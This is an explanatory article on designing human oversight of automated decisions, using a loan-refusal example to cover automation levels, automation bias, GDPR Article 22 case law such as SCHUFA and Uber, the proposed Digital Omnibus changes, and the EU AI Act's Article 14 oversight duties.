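# Designing meaningful human oversight in high-stakes automated decisions

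## What human oversight of automated decisions is, and why it is hard

Human oversight of automated decisions is the practice of having a person watch, approve or correct a computer system's decisions. Banks, welfare agencies, hospitals and vehicle developers all use it, sometimes because a law requires it or because they do not trust the system alone. The practice is older than today's AI. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors standard, defines automation as a device or system independently doing a job that a human used to do. The human is often left with the job of overseeing the system.

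A woman applies to her bank for a €12,000 loan. Software reads her application and credit record, estimates how likely she is to default, compares the estimate with a cut-off and marks the application for refusal. A clerk must confirm the refusal before the bank sends the letter. The refusal is an automated decision, meaning one that a computer system makes or largely determines, whether by fixed rules or by a model that has learned from past cases. The clerk is the overseer, and also a reviewer because the job is to check individual cases. Under the EU AI Act, the European Union's law on AI systems, the company that developed the software and put it on the market is the provider, and the bank that uses it is the deployer.

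Suppose the clerk opens the file, finds that the software counted one debt twice, and grants the loan. This is an override, a human decision that departs from the system's output. Granting the loan on a hunch, against a sound score, would also be an override. If the clerk confirms the refusal without opening the file, that is rubber-stamping. If the bank handles every refusal that way, a regulator may well conclude that the refusals are solely automated decisions, the legal category for decisions with no meaningful human involvement.

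Two rates describe how well the clerk does. The catch rate is the share of the system's errors that the reviewer corrects. The false-override rate is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. Suppose the software decides 1,000 applications and gets 50 wrong. A clerk with a catch rate of 60% corrects 30 of those errors. If the same clerk has a false-override rate of 4%, he or she also wrongly changes 38 of the 950 correct decisions, and the bank ends up with 58 errors instead of 50. If the system errs in a share *e* of cases, review reduces errors only when the catch rate is more than (1 − *e*)/*e* times the false-override rate. That factor is 19 at an error rate of 5%, and it grows as the error rate falls. The bank can measure the catch rate by adding known mistakes, called seeded errors, to the clerk's queue and counting how many the clerk corrects.

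### In, on and out of the loop

The clerk is in the loop because no refusal takes effect until the clerk acts. If the bank sent refusals automatically while the clerk watched on a screen and could stop any of them, the clerk would be on the loop. If nobody took part while the system ran, people would be out of the loop.

Not everyone uses the terms this way. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) count as "in the loop" anyone involved in a particular decision made in conjunction with an algorithm. This includes many people whom others would place "on the loop". They also deliberately include people who achieve nothing, because they wanted to study the people whom laws actually put in the loop.

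They then call their own definition misleading, because whether a human is in the loop depends on where one draws it. If an elevator's task is to travel to the requested floor, it has had no human in the loop since elevator operators left. If the task includes choosing the floor, the passenger is in the loop. Similarly, a loop drawn around the single loan refusal contains only the clerk, while a wider one also contains the manager who set the cut-off and the analysts who chose the past loans used to train the model. The manager and analysts may each affect more applicants than the clerk does.

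### Levels and stages of automation

Engineers wanted a finer scale than three positions. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles, set out ten levels of automation. Here are the levels, paraphrased and applied to the loan.

| Level | What the computer does | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The clerk reads the file and decides |
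| 2 | Offers all the options | Software lists every possible response |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Software lists the two or three most suitable |
| 4 | Suggests one option | "Refuse" appears as advice |
| 5 | Acts if the human approves | The letter goes out when the clerk confirms |
| 6 | Acts unless the human vetoes in time | The letter goes out at five o'clock unless the clerk stops it |
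| 7 | Acts, then tells the human | The clerk gets a notice afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the human if asked | The clerk can look the case up |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the human if it determines that it should | The clerk sees only the cases the software flags |
| 10 | Acts without regard to the human | The clerk never hears of the case |

The bank's clerk is at level 5, where applicants wait for a decision if the clerk goes home early. At level 6, only one step away, the system would refuse those applicants without any action from the clerk.

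A single scale still doesn't show which part of the work the computer has taken over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Each stage can be anything from fully manual to fully automatic, and the level can differ between stages of the same system. The next table compares the loan with a drug alert and a test vehicle. In the drug alert, hospital software warns a doctor that a new prescription may interact with a medicine the patient already takes. The test vehicle is a prototype self-driving car with an employee behind the wheel.

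| Stage | Refused loan | Drug alert | Test vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High: software collects the credit data | High: software reads the medication list | High: sensors scan the road |
| Analysing it | High: software estimates the default risk | Medium: software spots the interaction, the doctor judges whether it matters | High: software identifies objects and predicts their movement |
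| Choosing | High: the cut-off produces a refusal | Low: the doctor chooses | High: software picks speed and path |
| Acting | Medium: the letter waits for the clerk | Low: the doctor signs or changes the order | High: software steers and brakes unless the driver takes over |

People describe all three cases as having a human in the loop, though strictly the driver is on the loop, and the three jobs have little in common. The clerk receives a finished decision and can, in principle, take as long as needed to review it. The doctor is already making a decision when a warning interrupts, and risks alert fatigue, which means paying less attention to warnings after seeing many that were irrelevant or wrong. The driver may have nothing to do for hours and then almost no time to act.

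The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) defines six levels of vehicle automation. At level 0, a human does all the driving. At level 1 the car assists with steering or speed, and at level 2 with both, while the driver supervises throughout. A level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions but may prompt the human to take over. A level 4 car doesn't need a human to take over in those conditions, and a level 5 car can drive itself in all conditions. Crootof and colleagues caution that the scale rates what the system can do, not whether a human is in the loop. Even a level 5 car may have a human in the loop if the law gives its occupant a reason to take the controls.

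### What the person is there for

Policymakers who insist on human involvement seldom say what they want the human to do. Crootof and colleagues list nine possible roles. The most familiar is correction, which covers plain mistakes, biased results, and results that are reasonable in general but wrong for a particular person. In their example of the last kind, a system computes the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available, but the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who would refuse one. A person can also provide resilience, by taking over or shutting the system down when it fails, or friction, by slowing it down.

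Other roles concern the people the decision affects. A person can give them reasons for the decision, which may lead them to see it as more legitimate. Crootof and colleagues cite some evidence for this from a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman, in which people considered decisions less legitimate as AI's role in them grew, although the origin of the data mattered far more. A person can also respect the applicant's dignity by giving her a hearing. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, argues that courts and agencies owe people a chance to plead their case to someone who can understand viscerally what a prison stay or a loss of benefits means.

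The remaining four roles are accountability (someone answers for the outcome), interface (someone enters the data and passes on the result), "warm body" (someone is kept in the process to preserve a job), and "stand-in" (someone is there to show that something has been done). The authors suspect that many humans in the loop today are stand-ins.

Each role calls for different powers. To correct errors, the clerk must be able to change the result. To justify a refusal, the clerk must understand how the software reached it, but needs no power to alter it. To absorb the blame, the clerk need only be present, a position for which Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone". So a design that is good for one purpose can fail another. If the bank moved its reviewers to a back office, removed the applicants' names and allowed twenty minutes a file, the reviewers might well catch more errors,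 but no applicant would get a hearing. If a branch employee instead listened to the applicant and explained the refusal with care, but could not change the result, no errors would be corrected. By the standard in Jotwell, that conversation would not be a proper hearing either, because the person who hears the applicant must be the one who decides.

People may also cite one purpose for human oversight when they have another in mind. For example, professionals who want to keep their jobs have a strong incentive to argue that the system needs someone to catch its errors. That may be true, but Crootof and colleagues point out that a better algorithm would be another way to address those errors.

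### "Meaningful" and "effective"

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. The EDPS considers oversight meaningful when it improves the quality of decisions and is more than a formality, with a human "empowered and positioned to monitor the system in a substantive way". It considers oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm or making decisions fairer.

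The two definitions overlap because both include better decisions. It is clearer to use "meaningful" only for oversight by someone able to understand, question and change the outcome. An inspector can judge that from the clerk's training, screen, workload and authority. Effectiveness can be judged only from results, because a clerk with every necessary power may still miss most of the wrong refusals.

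*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a research seminar, judges oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. It describes three increasingly demanding ways to do this. In handover, the human takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the human spots inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the human corrects the bad outputs and keeps the good ones, so that the two together outperform either alone. The clerk who raised the number of errors from 50 to 58 was doing error detection but fell far short of synergy.

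Under the same framework, the clerk may not count as an overseer. Gaube and colleagues separate a task layer, where people do the job with the AI, from an oversight layer, where people monitor how that work goes. In their hospital example, the radiologist who reviews the AI's flags on a head scan belongs to the task layer, and the senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses belongs to the oversight layer. The line is not sharp, because they also count a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report as providing real-time oversight. Still, a clerk who handles every refusal may be just part of the lending process, and the bank would then need someone else to notice if the clerks were confirming all of them.

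### Why people find it hard

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why human oversight is hard, and it is mostly about chemical and power plants. Bainbridge describes designers who regard the human operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, which tend to include the hardest cases, and the designers give little thought to how to support that work.

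One such task is watching. Citing vigilance experiments from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then someone must notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also did not favour making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. That concern is relevant to seeded errors, though planting a few test files is milder than degrading the system itself.

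The other task is taking over, and automation removes the practice it requires. Manual skills fade without use, and people retrieve knowledge less efficiently when they rarely need it. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Bainbridge observed that those who controlled plants by hand might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes early to get a feel for the process, but someone called to take over in a sudden emergency has no time to do this. A takeover usually comes after something has gone wrong, so it demands more skill than average from someone with less practice. She worried that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. A bank whose senior reviewers once assessed loans by hand may be in the same position.

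Bainbridge called checking the computer's decisions "an impossible task" for the operator. The organisation installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, yet the operator must now check that it does the job well. The computer weighs more factors, and does so faster, so the operator cannot follow its reasoning in real time and can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why it should prevail when the operator and the computer disagree.

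The argument is weaker where the person knows something that the system does not. A clerk who learns that the applicant missed two payments while in hospital has grounds to depart from the score without recomputing it. Loan offices also mostly lack the time pressure of a control room. The concerns about lost practice and tedium apply better there. Bainbridge described monitoring as both very boring and very responsible. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) likewise treats turning active controllers into passive monitors as a potentially problematic design choice, especially when society still holds them responsible for what the system does.

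Complacency is the tendency to check a system less because it has been working well. A complacent clerk stops opening files. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output without enough checking, even against contrary evidence. A clerk with this bias opens the file, sees a payslip that contradicts the software's income figure, and accepts the software's figure anyway. According to the EDPS, this bias is strongest when the system works on specialised data that people feel unqualified to question, and radiologists of every experience level have shown it in experiments.

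Human review can also go wrong for reasons other than deference to the machine. The EDPS describes experiments by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some saw recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others saw recommendations from a system that was not. They were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, which closer attention would not have corrected.

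When a clerk accepts a refusal mainly because the software produced it, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) considers the process effectively automated. The researcher Ben Wagner has called this "quasi-automation". Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants deployers to presume the process is automated and to set up oversight as if the system were acting alone.

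## Deciding whether a decision is solely automated under GDPR Article 22

A bank whose clerks confirm automated refusals without opening the file has a legal problem as well as a practical one. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, treats this right as a prohibition, so an organisation that takes such a decision when no exception applies breaks the law even if the person never complains. The UK has since replaced its version of the article.

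An organisation can work through Article 22 as five questions:

1. Is there a decision about a person?
2. Does it have legal effects on that person, or affect him or her in a similarly significant way?
3. Is it based solely on automated processing?
4. If so, does an exception apply, because the decision is necessary for a contract, because EU or national law authorises it, or because the person gave explicit consent?
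5. Which safeguards does the organisation then owe?

If the answer to any of the first three questions is no, Article 22 does not apply, but the rest of the GDPR does, and the AI Act's oversight duties may also apply. If all three answers are yes and no exception applies, the organisation may not make the decision this way. These duties fall on the controller, the GDPR's name for whoever determines the purposes and means of processing personal data. The controller is usually the deployer, but a company that supplies scores can also be one.

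For the refused loan, the first two questions are easy. The main guidance on them comes from the Article 29 Working Party, a group of national data protection authorities that the European Data Protection Board replaced in 2018. Its guidelines on automated decisions give cancelling a contract and denying a statutory benefit as examples of legal effects, and list decisions about credit, jobs, health services and education among those that can have similarly significant effects. Targeted advertising usually doesn't qualify, but the Working Party made an exception for cases such as repeatedly showing adverts for high-interest loans to someone in financial difficulty.

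### Human involvement before and after the decision

The third question is the most difficult. The Working Party wrote that a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies the system's output without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. For oversight to count, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

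A clerk who needs a manager's permission to grant a loan, and never gets it, fails this test for lack of authority. One who does not know what the score measures lacks competence, and one who sees the score and the applicant's name but not the payslips lacks the relevant data. The Working Party also told controllers that the impact assessment the GDPR requires for high-risk processing should record how much human involvement there is and at what stage. The guidelines do not bind courts, and they set no minimum time per file or minimum override rate. The Dutch data protection authority has since published more practical guidance.

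A human can also review a decision after it is made. When a controller relies on the contract or consent exception, the individual may demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the outcome. The Working Party expects this reviewer, too, to examine all the relevant data, including anything new the individual supplies, and to have the power to change the decision.

Meaningful human review before the decision takes the case outside Article 22, but a controller that offers review only on request still needs an exception. A bank that refuses 10,000 applicants a year would have to review all 10,000 cases under the first arrangement, but only 300 under the second if 3% of the applicants asked. It could then spend far longer on each case, but applicants who did not know they could ask, or who assumed the computer was right, would get no review.

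### Exceptions and safeguards

The contract exception depends on the meaning of "necessary". Under the Working Party's strict reading, a fully automated decision is not necessary if the controller could reach the same goal by an effective but less intrusive method. The Working Party accepted that an employer with an exceptionally large number of applications might need automation to draw up a shortlist. A bank that already employs clerks to review refusals would find it harder to argue that full automation is necessary.

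Consent must be freely given, so an applicant who cannot get a loan without agreeing to an automated decision may not have validly consented. A bank relying on consent should offer a human decision as a real alternative. If a national or EU law authorises the automated decision, that law must itself contain suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

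The controller must also provide meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. This matters for oversight because an applicant who doesn't know what the system relied on can say little to the human reviewer to challenge the decision.

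### SCHUFA: when a score is already a decision

Banks often buy credit scores, which estimate how likely people are to repay, from agencies such as SCHUFA, the best known in Germany. In December 2023, the Court of Justice rejected SCHUFA's argument that it made no decisions because the lenders granted or refused the loans (case C-634/21).

The case began when a lender refused a loan to a person the Court calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to provide access to the data and remove allegedly wrong entries. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. Hesse's data protection authority declined to act. OQ sued, and the Wiesbaden administrative court asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score could itself be a decision under Article 22.

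The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court of Justice read the word broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. The Court considered the score automated because it was a form of profiling. The Wiesbaden court had found that a lender "draws strongly" on the score, and that a poor score leads to refusal in almost all cases. On those facts, the Court of Justice held that the score itself significantly affects the applicant. The credit agency therefore takes an automated decision when it produces the score, even though the lender sends the refusal.

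The Court's main concern was a gap in protection. If only the lender's final step counted as the decision, the agency could say that it had merely prepared the decision, and the lender could cite its clerk's involvement. The applicant could not then use Article 22 to get an explanation from the agency, and the lender generally could not give one because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

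Whether SCHUFA could rely on an exception was a separate question. The Wiesbaden court doubted that Germany's law on credit scoring was compatible with EU law, and the Court of Justice left that for the Wiesbaden court to decide.

It is unclear how much a lender must rely on a score for that reliance to count as "strongly". A lender might refuse almost everyone with a low score because its staff defer to the score, or because they examine each file carefully and find that people with low scores are nearly always bad risks. The Court relied on a finding about outcomes, which would be the same in both cases. It is also unclear how far the reasoning extends to other scores, such as those for fraud or job applications, and how an agency would know how its customers use the scores it sells.

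The SCHUFA rule is harder to apply to scores that a bank calculates itself. If every influential in-house score were already a decision, careful review by a clerk could never take a case outside Article 22, and the Working Party's test would have little purpose. The rule is probably better read as limited to cases where one organisation scores and another decides, since that is where the gap in legal protection arises, although the Court did not say so.

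### How authorities and courts have applied the rules

The German data protection blog datenschutz notizen reports an Austrian case in which a consumer applied online to the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft, which confirmed the application and then rejected it within about a minute. The supplier had used a score from the credit agency KSV1870. After complaints initiated by the privacy group noyb, the Austrian data protection authority reconstructed the process and found no human involvement in the rejection.

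In September 2025 the authority held that both the supplier and KSV1870 had taken automated decisions. It accepted that the supplier's automated check was necessary for entering into a contract, but reprimanded the supplier for failing to explain it. KSV1870 had no contract with the consumer, no legal authorisation and no explicit consent, so the authority barred it from using that consumer's data to calculate scores for automated decisions unless the consumer agreed.

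A credit agency may be unable to rely on its customer's contract exception. It could argue that the exception applies because Article 22 refers to a contract with "a data controller", which could include a customer such as an energy supplier. Still, an agency that wants to avoid the issue has good reason to ask its customers how much weight they give the score.

In its decision of 30 September 2025, the Hamburg data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 that had rejected credit card applications without human intervention and answered applicants' questions with boilerplate. According to datenschutz notizen, the fine was for failing to give meaningful information about the rejections. A company could commit the same breach even if an Article 22 exception allowed it to automate the decisions.

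The Amsterdam cases involving the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola examined whether people had really been involved in decisions about drivers. Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers it accused of fraud, and said that its software only flagged suspicious activity while specialist staff made the decision. A district court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had failed to show that its employees' part was much more than symbolic. The appeal court also found that ride allocation and Ola's use of fraud scores involved automated decisions, and ordered the companies to tell drivers more about how these systems worked.

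The Uber ruling is the most useful of these for someone designing oversight, because Uber had a review team and still lost. Having a review team proves little if the company cannot show what the reviewers examined, what they knew and whether they could have reached a different result.

### A lender whose staff confirm 98% of refusals

Suppose a bank's own software proposes refusing 10,000 loan applications in a year. Clerks confirm 9,800 of the refusals and grant the other 200 loans. Are the 9,800 refusals solely automated?

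The 98% agreement rate is not enough to determine whether the clerks had a real part in the decisions, because it doesn't measure how many wrong refusals they caught. If all 200 of their overrides were correct, they caught 80% of the wrong refusals if there were 250, but only 13% if there were 1,500. To find out which is closer to the truth, the bank would need to have a sample of cases checked independently or plant known errors among the proposed refusals. Even then, a low catch rate would be evidence, but not proof, that the clerks had no real part in the decisions.

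These facts would matter more:

| Fact to establish | Suggests a solely automated decision | Suggests meaningful involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Power to override | A manager must approve each override and seldom does | The clerk can grant the loan alone |
| Material on screen | The score and a "confirm" button | The score, its main reasons, payslips and the applicant's comments |
| Time spent | Most files close within seconds | Time varies with the difficulty of the file |
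| The 200 overrides | Nearly all fix one known software fault | Clerks cite different evidence in different files |
| Incentives | Overrides count against the clerk's targets | The bank checks confirmations as closely as overrides |
| Records | Identical stock phrases | Reasons that refer to the particular applicant |

No single factor decides the case, although the bank would find it very hard to defend a review by clerks who had no power to override the system. If clerks spent about twenty seconds on each file and their 200 overrides all corrected misspelt names, the other 9,800 refusals would almost certainly be solely automated. If they read the documents, could grant loans themselves and overrode refusals for a range of recorded reasons, the bank would have a good argument that Article 22 did not apply, even if they upheld 98% of refusals. A bank that cannot produce this evidence should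 expect to lose, as Uber did.

The answer could change if the bank bought the score from an agency. The clerks' work might then be enough to keep the bank's own decision outside Article 22, but the 98% figure could still help show that the bank "draws strongly" on the score. If so, the agency would need an exception under Article 22.

A bank that concludes its refusals are solely automated can either give its clerks real influence over them or rely on an exception and provide human intervention on request. Keeping the clerks in their current role is the worst choice, because the bank pays for them without getting better decisions or legal protection.

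### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. In *Beyond Simplification*, the digital rights network EDRi objects that the new wording would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. EDRi also objects that it would let a controller treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even where a person could have made the same decision.

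The change to the necessity test is more important because, under the looser test, the bank in the example could no longer lose the contract exception merely because it has clerks who could do the work. Applicants would keep the right to human intervention afterwards. "Not unless" and "only if" have much the same logical meaning, and the list of exceptions would stay, but the new wording could still influence courts, which tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly.

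EDRi expects automated decisions to become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and warns that human intervention could become a formality. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, also objects to making automated decisions easier. The Commission argues that the change would provide legal certainty. On a strict reading of "necessary", hardly any automated decision would qualify, because a person could make almost all of them, if more slowly. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, supports the package more generally, arguing that regulators' "maximalist readings" made reform necessary.

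In the KSV1870 case, the Austrian authority accepted the energy supplier's automated check as necessary under the present law, so not every authority follows the strict reading. But companies elsewhere in the EU cannot count on their own authorities to agree, and a common rule would help them. The critics' concern about default automation seems well founded where clerks now actually assess applications, since the bank could remove them, but applicants would lose very little where clerks only rubber-stamp decisions.

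The package's proposed changes to access requests could matter as much, because Article 22 is of limited use to people who cannot find out that a machine made the decision. According to EDRi, the Commission's text would let controllers refuse, delay or charge for requests for access to personal data on grounds such as alleged abuse. The SCHUFA case began with an access request. Turki (2026) notes in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that Uber drivers used such requests to defend their rights as workers, and cites a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the proposal would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU.

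The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, has been more cautious than the Commission. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early Council compromise that appeared to drop the change to the structure of Article 22. In June the Council's presidency circulated a note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), opposing substantive revision of the GDPR's core principles and concepts. Its long list of GDPR simplifications did not include automated decisions. But the question remained open, because a revised draft that month, the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), still had marked-up text on Article 22 and contractual necessity.

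Member states' ambassadors agreed a negotiating position on 21 October 2026, over the opposition of Germany, Austria and Estonia (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). White's summary, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, covers the definition of personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting, but not Article 22, which does not show that the article would stay unchanged. A deployer whose plans depend on the change should check the wording of the mandate, Council document 14756/26.

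The mandate is not law. When Rijo (2026) described the agreement in late October, in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, Parliament had no position and its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Rudl reports that Parliament should settle its position in February 2027. Parliament and the Council can begin negotiating a final text only after that, and the present Article 22 applies in the meantime.

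## Meeting the EU AI Act's human-oversight duties

A bank whose clerks play a real part in each refusal may fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the AI Act still applies to its software. The Act requires human oversight of every high-risk AI system, even where a person makes the final decision. These duties have not started yet, and for credit and hiring systems they begin on 2 December 2027.

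The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain two ways a system can be high-risk. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety assessment, as some medical devices do. Or the provider may intend it for a use listed in Annex III of the Act. The Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples.

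The Act covers only systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs. It probably doesn't cover a program that follows a rule written by a person to refuse every applicant below a fixed income, although Article 22 of the GDPR could still apply.

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider and the deployer. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Before selling the system, the provider chooses the oversight measures and builds them in or specifies them for the deployer to carry out. For example, the provider could build in an override button and state in the instructions how many files a clerk can properly review in a day. The deployer must follow those instructions. Article 26 also requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority,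 and to support them.

A bank that develops credit software for its own use is both provider and deployer. A company can also become a provider by changing a system's purpose, for example by using a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants.

### The five abilities in Article 14(4)

The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things that overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". It doesn't prescribe designs, so each provider has to work out what the list means for its own product.

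Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults (point a). The provider of a CV-ranking system could tell recruiters which jobs and groups of applicants it used in testing, give the error rates for each, and flag any CV unlike those it tested. It could also chart each week's scores against the usual pattern, so that recruiters might notice if an update lowers the scores of applicants with foreign degrees. To show that this works, the provider could introduce such a fault in a trial and record how long recruiters take to spot it.

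The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to remain aware of automation bias (Article 14(4)(b)). A warning on the screen and a training module might satisfy the literal wording. A credit-scoring system could go further by hiding the score until the clerk has recorded a provisional view of the file. Comparing how often clerks accept wrong scores with and without this feature would be more informative than course certificates, which prove only that clerks have heard of automation bias.

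Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly (point c). A clerk who sees "high risk" may assume that the applicant will probably default, when perhaps 12 in 100 such applicants do. The provider could display that figure along with the factors that lowered the score most. It would then need evidence that clerks can explain sample outputs correctly and that the displayed factors strongly affect the score. It can test the factors by changing them and recalculating the score.

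Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all (point d). A recruiter who sees only the top twenty names cannot reverse the rejection of the twenty-first, so a hiring system needs to show recruiters the applicants it ranked low. Overriding a result should take no more effort than accepting it, and the change must reach every connected system, or the applicant may still get an automatic rejection email. The provider could check this by tracing test overrides from the recruiter's click to the message the applicant receives.

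Finally, overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a halt in a safe state (point e). A machine is often safe once it stops moving, but stopping a credit system leaves loan applicants waiting for an answer. The system could hold all outgoing refusals, including any already scheduled, and move open applications to a manual queue. In a drill, the provider could count the letters that still went out after someone pressed the stop button, and the bank could check whether its staff can handle the queue.

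### What the deployer must add

Deployers have their own duty to give overseers authority because a provider can build an override button but can't stop a bank from requiring a manager's approval each time a clerk uses it. The Act leaves deployers free to organise their staff, and sets no minimum time per file or ratio of reviewers to cases. A bank preparing for an inspection would want records of its clerks' training and workload, a written statement of their power to grant loans, and the name of someone they can ask about a puzzling score.

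The deployer must also monitor the system as the instructions describe and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If the system appears to present a risk, the deployer must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities.

Some deployers must assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. They include public bodies, as well as lenders that score individuals, but generally not private employers that use CV-sorting tools. The assessment must describe how the deployer will carry out human oversight, so the authority can compare this written commitment with actual practice. On 16 November 2026, the European Commission published a draft template for the assessment and invited comments until 15 January 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*).

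### Two people for remote biometric identification

Article 14(5) has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other biometric data with a database. For example, a stadium that uses cameras to look for banned fans, where other laws allow it, may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

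The rule does not cover one-to-one checks. In an example from the European Commission's draft guidelines, a border gate that compares a traveller's face with the image in the passport chip is not carrying out remote identification unless it searches a criminal database at the same time.

The word "separately" matters because it affects how many false matches get past both checkers. If each checker misses 30% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 9%. If the second checker can see the first one's answer, or the same blurred image misleads them both, the figure could be close to 30%. A provider should therefore hide each answer until both checkers have decided. Adding a second check also means rejecting more correct matches. If each person wrongly rejects 5% of them, requiring both to confirm loses almost 10%.

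EU or national lawmakers can pass a law exempting law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the rule if they consider it disproportionate there. Such an exemption removes the Act's most concrete oversight rule from the areas where a false match can do the most harm, by leading to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

### Systems that escape the high-risk category

Under Article 6(3), a provider can treat an Annex III system as not high-risk if it meets any one of four conditions:

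- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a human has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human's assessment without proper human review;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

Some systems are exempt from the oversight duties because they do not materially influence the decision. The European Commission's draft guidelines interpret the conditions for this exemption narrowly. Sorting school applications by grade level can qualify, but labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" probably can't. A tool that shows a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions may be preparatory, whereas one that recommends an outcome for the claim is not. Providers also can't gain the exemption by splitting a system into modules, because under the draft, modules that jointly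 influence a decision count as a single system.

A system on the Annex III list that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate things such as someone's reliability or economic situation, so software that scores loan applicants cannot use the exemption, however carefully clerks review its scores. More generally, the draft guidelines say a provider cannot exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

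Human involvement can still help a provider show that a tool only prepares or refines human work, which gives companies and agencies a reason to describe their reviewers as decisive. For example, a tool might summarise benefit claims without scoring the claimants. If caseworkers read the whole file and use the summary to navigate it, the tool looks preparatory. If they read only the summary, and it omits a hospital stay, the tool may determine the outcome. The provider itself assesses whether the tool is preparatory. An agency that commissioned the tool would prefer that description, which would also help it argue that Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply.

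The exemption creates a perverse incentive. The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply to an exempt system, so an agency that successfully argues that its caseworkers make the decisions avoids the duties that would help ensure they do.

A provider that claims the exemption must still document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, where the Commission encourages deployers to check for such claims. Authorities can order corrections and can penalise a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. But the provider's document describes how it intends people to use the tool, so an authority that wants to know how caseworkers actually use it would do better to look at how often they open the full file.

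### Dates, standards and guidelines

The AI part of the Digital Omnibus is already law, unlike the proposed changes to Article 22. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (EUR-Lex, 2026) was signed on 8 July 2026. It took effect on 27 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes. That was six days before the duties for Annex III systems would otherwise have begun.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
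|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14. For changes to other articles, deployers can consult Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks up the whole Act.

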